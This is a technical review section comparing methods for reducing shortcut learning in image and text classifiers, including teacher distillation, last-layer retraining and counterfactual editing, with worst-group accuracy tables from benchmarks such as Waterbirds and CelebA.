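Suppose a hospital has 500 clean X-rays and 2,500 that contain a shortcut. It could use them in at least four ways:

- Train a teacher on the clean images and distil it into a student that trains on the others.
- Train one network on all 3,000 images.
- Train a network on the 2,500 images with the shortcut, then retrain its last layer on the clean ones.
- Train a network on the clean images alone.

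Distillation is worth the trouble only if it beats the other three. For a fair comparison, each option needs the same validation images and the same effort in choosing settings. Just Train Twice lost 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it without group labels, a drop larger than the difference between most methods. Fair comparisons are uncommon. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), researchers often develop these methods in isolation, make slightly different assumptions about the available data, and rarely test against similar approaches.

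Two of the distillation studies came close to a fair test. Kenfack and colleagues found that learning from ten teachers was at most 3 points better than retraining the small model's own last layer. For comparison with distillation, Lee and Lee trained their small model directly with GroupDRO, the method that had produced their teacher. Distillation with DeTT was 6 points better than direct training on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA, but 2 points worse on CivilComments. It was 23 points better on MultiNLI, probably because the small model also gained some of the larger teacher's language ability.

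### Last-layer retraining step by step

Last-layer retraining is the strongest simple rival to a teacher. Kirichenko and colleagues carry it out as follows:

1. Train a network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the feature extractor $\phi$ fixed.
3. From a held-out set with group labels, take every example in the smallest group and an equal number at random from each of the others.
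4. Fit a new last layer $w$ to these examples.
5. Repeat the selection and fitting ten times and average the weights.

The new layer minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(y_i,\ \mathrm{softmax}(w\,\phi(x_i))\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The second term penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Its strength, $\lambda$, is the only setting to tune. Once the features have been computed, fitting the layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images.

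The method works because the network's features usually describe the core feature already. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the scores for a picture are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a lake adds 3 to the score for "waterbird" and a sparrow subtracts 2. The total is 1, so the network wrongly answers "waterbird". If a new last layer reduces the lake's contribution to 0.5, the total becomes −1.5 and the network correctly answers "landbird".

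| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Worst group, last layer retrained | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Average, ordinary training | 98.1% | 95.3% | 82.8% | 92.1% |
| Average, last layer retrained | 94.2% | 91.3% | 82.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy falls by four or five points on three of the datasets, partly because it rewards use of the shortcut.

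Retraining works much less well on images the network has already seen than on held-out ones, probably because the network has memorised the conflicting images it was trained on. Retraining also requires the network's features to contain the core feature already. When the correlation in the Dominoes images was perfect, Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the core feature if it was a second handwritten digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck.

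### Retraining with fewer labels

Labelling the groups is the costly part. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested how unbalanced the held-out set can be by keeping its size fixed and reducing the share of examples from the worst group. With a quarter as many worst-group examples as a balanced set would have, they still got 67% of the improvement on average. On CelebA, that meant 23 blond men in a set of 368 photographs.

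They then balanced only the classes, which requires no group labels:

| Worst-group accuracy | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | None | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer retrained, no balancing | None | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Last layer retrained, balanced classes | None | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
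| SELF, random examples | Tuning only | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| SELF, examples chosen by disagreement | Tuning only | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Last layer retrained, balanced groups | Fitting and tuning | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Ordinary training also used the held-out examples here, so it had the same information as class-balanced retraining. Saving those examples to retrain the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points on CivilComments, 11 on Waterbirds and 6.5 on CelebA. So how a method uses its data can make a large difference even without a teacher.

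The Waterbirds result overstates how well the method works, because the dataset's held-out images show each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the backgrounds. But LaBonte and colleagues also split the ordinary training set, using 95% for the network and 5% for the last layer, and worst-group accuracy still improved on every dataset except MultiNLI. They can't explain the improvement, since both parts are equally unbalanced. On MultiNLI, they suspect that the network needed all the data to learn good features.

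SELF, their other method, selects a small set of examples on which the finished network and an earlier version of it disagree most. A person labels them, and the last layer is then fine-tuned on them. As few as 20 labels can be enough, although choosing the settings still takes some group labels. Unlike Just Train Twice, SELF doesn't assume that the earlier version is more biased. That assumption fails on CivilComments, because worst-group accuracy falls as training goes on. It is less clear how much the selection contributes, since random examples did slightly better on CivilComments and only 2 to 6 points worse elsewhere.

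### What the X-ray teacher's rivals lacked

Boland and colleagues gave the clean 20% of their images only to the teacher, and they describe no competing method that used them. None of their controls, such as the ImageNet teacher or the confidence penalty, tests how well using the clean images without a teacher would have worked.

Judging by the paper's other results, simply adding the clean images to the student's training data would probably not have matched the teacher. In the hardest setting, all the student's diseased X-rays had the shortcut and none of the healthy ones did. The clean images would have added about 290 diseased X-rays without it, so the shortcut would have predicted 90% of the labels instead of all of them. Even in tests at 85% with the fixed square, the gap in true positive rate was 0.735 for ordinary training and 0.624 for GroupDRO, while the student trained with the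 teacher had a gap of 0.079 at 100%. On skin images with the moving square, though, GroupDRO's gap at 85% was 0.097, close to the student's 0.074 at 100%.

Last-layer retraining might have done better than pooling. On X-rays with no shortcut, the ordinary network trained with the moving square had an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.754 for a network trained on clean data. It had evidently learned much of what it needed to recognise the disease, so a new last layer might have been enough. The AUC was 0.599 after training with the fixed square and 0.491, about the same as guessing, after training with noise. Those networks may have learned too little about the disease for a new last layer to help. However, a test without the shortcut can understate what the features contain, because the missing shortcut may push a network's predictions towards "healthy".

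Boland and colleagues could have run this test without collecting new data. They had 771 validation X-rays in which the shortcut was equally common in both classes, but used them only to decide when to stop training. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group-labelled data should use it to improve the model as well as to tune it.

### What the counterfactual teacher's rivals lacked

Bender and colleagues think their method was at a disadvantage because the competing methods had perfect group labels. But labels are of limited use when most of the datasets have only about eight images in each conflicting group. Kirichenko and colleagues, by contrast, had 182 held-out photographs of blond men. Bender and colleagues did not compare their method with retraining the student's last layer directly on some of the less biased data that the oracle learned from.

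Diffusion augmentation is a good control for the image generator. It uses the same diffusion model as the counterfactual generator, but it helped on only two of the five datasets, and by much less, so the generator alone can't explain the gains from counterfactual distillation. Those gains could still come from the oracle's better data, which reaches the student through the oracle's judgements.

### What each method needs

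The table compares the requirements of the main methods for classification. "Validation" means labelled data for choosing settings or deciding when to stop.

| Method | Clean data | Group labels | Knowledge of the shortcut | Image generator | Human time | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | No | Tuning only | To write the labels | No | Labelling a small set by group | With group labels |
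| GroupDRO | No | Every training example | Yes | No | Labelling everything by group | With group labels |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced groups | No, but a balanced held-out set | Held-out set | Yes | No | Labelling the held-out set by group | With group labels |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced classes | No | No | No | No | Almost none | None |
| DeTT with a GroupDRO teacher | No | Every example the teacher trains on | Yes | No | Labelling everything by group | With group labels |
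| Clean teacher for X-rays | 5–20% of the images | No | Enough to pick clean images | No | Checking the teacher's images | Balanced in most tests |
| Activation penalties | 1–10% of the images | No | Yes | No | Checking the teacher's images | With the shortcut altered |
| Counterfactual distillation | Only to train an oracle | No | No | Yes | Hours of judging pictures, unless an oracle does it | Altered images that the teacher judges |
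| Confidence regularisation | No | No | Yes, or an assumption that it is easy to learn | No | Building the bias-only model | None |

Class-balanced last-layer retraining needs the least extra information, so it is sensible to try first. But it depends on examples that conflict with the spurious correlation. If neither the training data nor the held-out data has any, someone has to supply clean images or generate new ones.

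Consistency training in language models also has a simple alternative, since anyone who can write prompts with and without a cue could try deleting the cue before giving the prompt to the model. But deletion only removes cues that somebody anticipated, whereas the training by Chua and colleagues also reduced the influence of most of the other cues they tested.

### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

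Most of these comparisons measure reliance on a single shortcut, which can hide effects on other shortcuts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a model has to recognise a car's body type and can use the background or an object beside the car as a shortcut. On UrbanCars and ImageNet, they found that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. Du and colleagues' counter-teaching had a mild version of this problem, as it reduced the race gap but widened the gender gap.

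Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple linear model. If a feature points to the right label in a share $\rho$ of the training examples, its weight is

$$s=\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The model adds the weights of the features that point to the right label and subtracts the weights of those that don't. It answers correctly if the total is above zero. Correcting a shortcut sets its weight to zero.

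Suppose the car itself points to the right label 85% of the time, the background 90% and the object 80%. Their weights are about 1.7, 2.2 and 1.4, and the totals are:

| Shortcut corrected | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 2.5 | −1.9 |
| Object | −0.5 | 3.9 | −0.5 |
| Background | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

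Correcting only the object makes the model fail whenever the background misleads, because the object had been offsetting the background. The hardest case still improves, from −1.9 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as more shortcuts are corrected, though accuracy can fall for particular groups. Correcting the background alone is enough here, so it makes sense to start with the strongest shortcut.

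Alavi reports that deep networks followed the same pattern on synthetic and real images. Interactions between real shortcuts may be less predictable. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers. It suggests that adding a weak shortcut may make a model rely less on a strong one, and describes the effects of such interactions as unknown. Li and colleagues say their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, reduces several shortcuts without this side effect.

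The linear model also gives a limit on a teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher sometimes keeps the old label on a picture in which the core feature has changed. If the core feature points to the right label in a share $p$ of examples and one shortcut with share $\rho$ is still uncorrected, every group stays correct only while the share of such mistakes is below

$$\frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}$$

When $p$ is 95%, the limit is 5.6% if the remaining shortcut is right 90% of the time, 17% if it is right 80%, and 50% if no shortcut remains. In noiseless simulations, a single mistake among 1,000 examples eventually reduced worst-group accuracy to zero, though regularisation made the model more tolerant of mistakes.

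Alavi's own method, PEEL, retrains a model on edited images after automatically checking that the core feature is unchanged. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it beat methods that use group labels when it was given a library of the exact edits suited to each benchmark. With generated edits, it did worse than with exact edits but still beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on knowing how to change the shortcut without changing anything else.

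### How realistic are the test shortcuts?

The squares, noise, letters and digits that researchers add to images differ from natural shortcuts in ways that favour some methods over others.

One difference is that natural correlations are often weaker than artificial ones. An added square can match the diagnosis on every image, which rules out methods that need conflicting examples and makes a clean teacher look most valuable. In Bender and colleagues' data, by contrast, follicle size predicts the label for 82% of the images, which leaves 272 conflicting images to learn from.

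Artificial shortcuts are also easy to separate from the core feature. Someone can cover a printed tag or erase a square without changing the lungs in the image. But follicles get larger as they develop, so no outline can separate size from development, and an edit that changes only the size may not look natural. Tests with tags and squares therefore tend to overstate how well methods based on marked regions or altered images work.

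Natural shortcuts also occur in groups that nobody has listed. Boland and colleagues note that shortcuts such as chest drains, heart-monitor cables, scanning protocols and patient demographics interact in complex ways. They tested two added shortcuts at once, but knew what both were. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, showing that a model avoids a known shortcut doesn't show that it uses meaningful features.

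Last-layer retraining has had mixed results on biases that networks learn from ordinary photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues greatly reduced an ImageNet network's reliance on backgrounds by retraining its last layer on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Its reliance on surface texture was harder to change. When texture and shape conflicted, the network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. These changes also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1% and 60.3%, respectively.

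The follicle images are the best available test of a teacher against a simple method on a natural shortcut. When Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison on these images, counterfactual distillation beat last-layer retraining by only 1.2 points. In the original study, it won by more than 40 points on the artificial squares.
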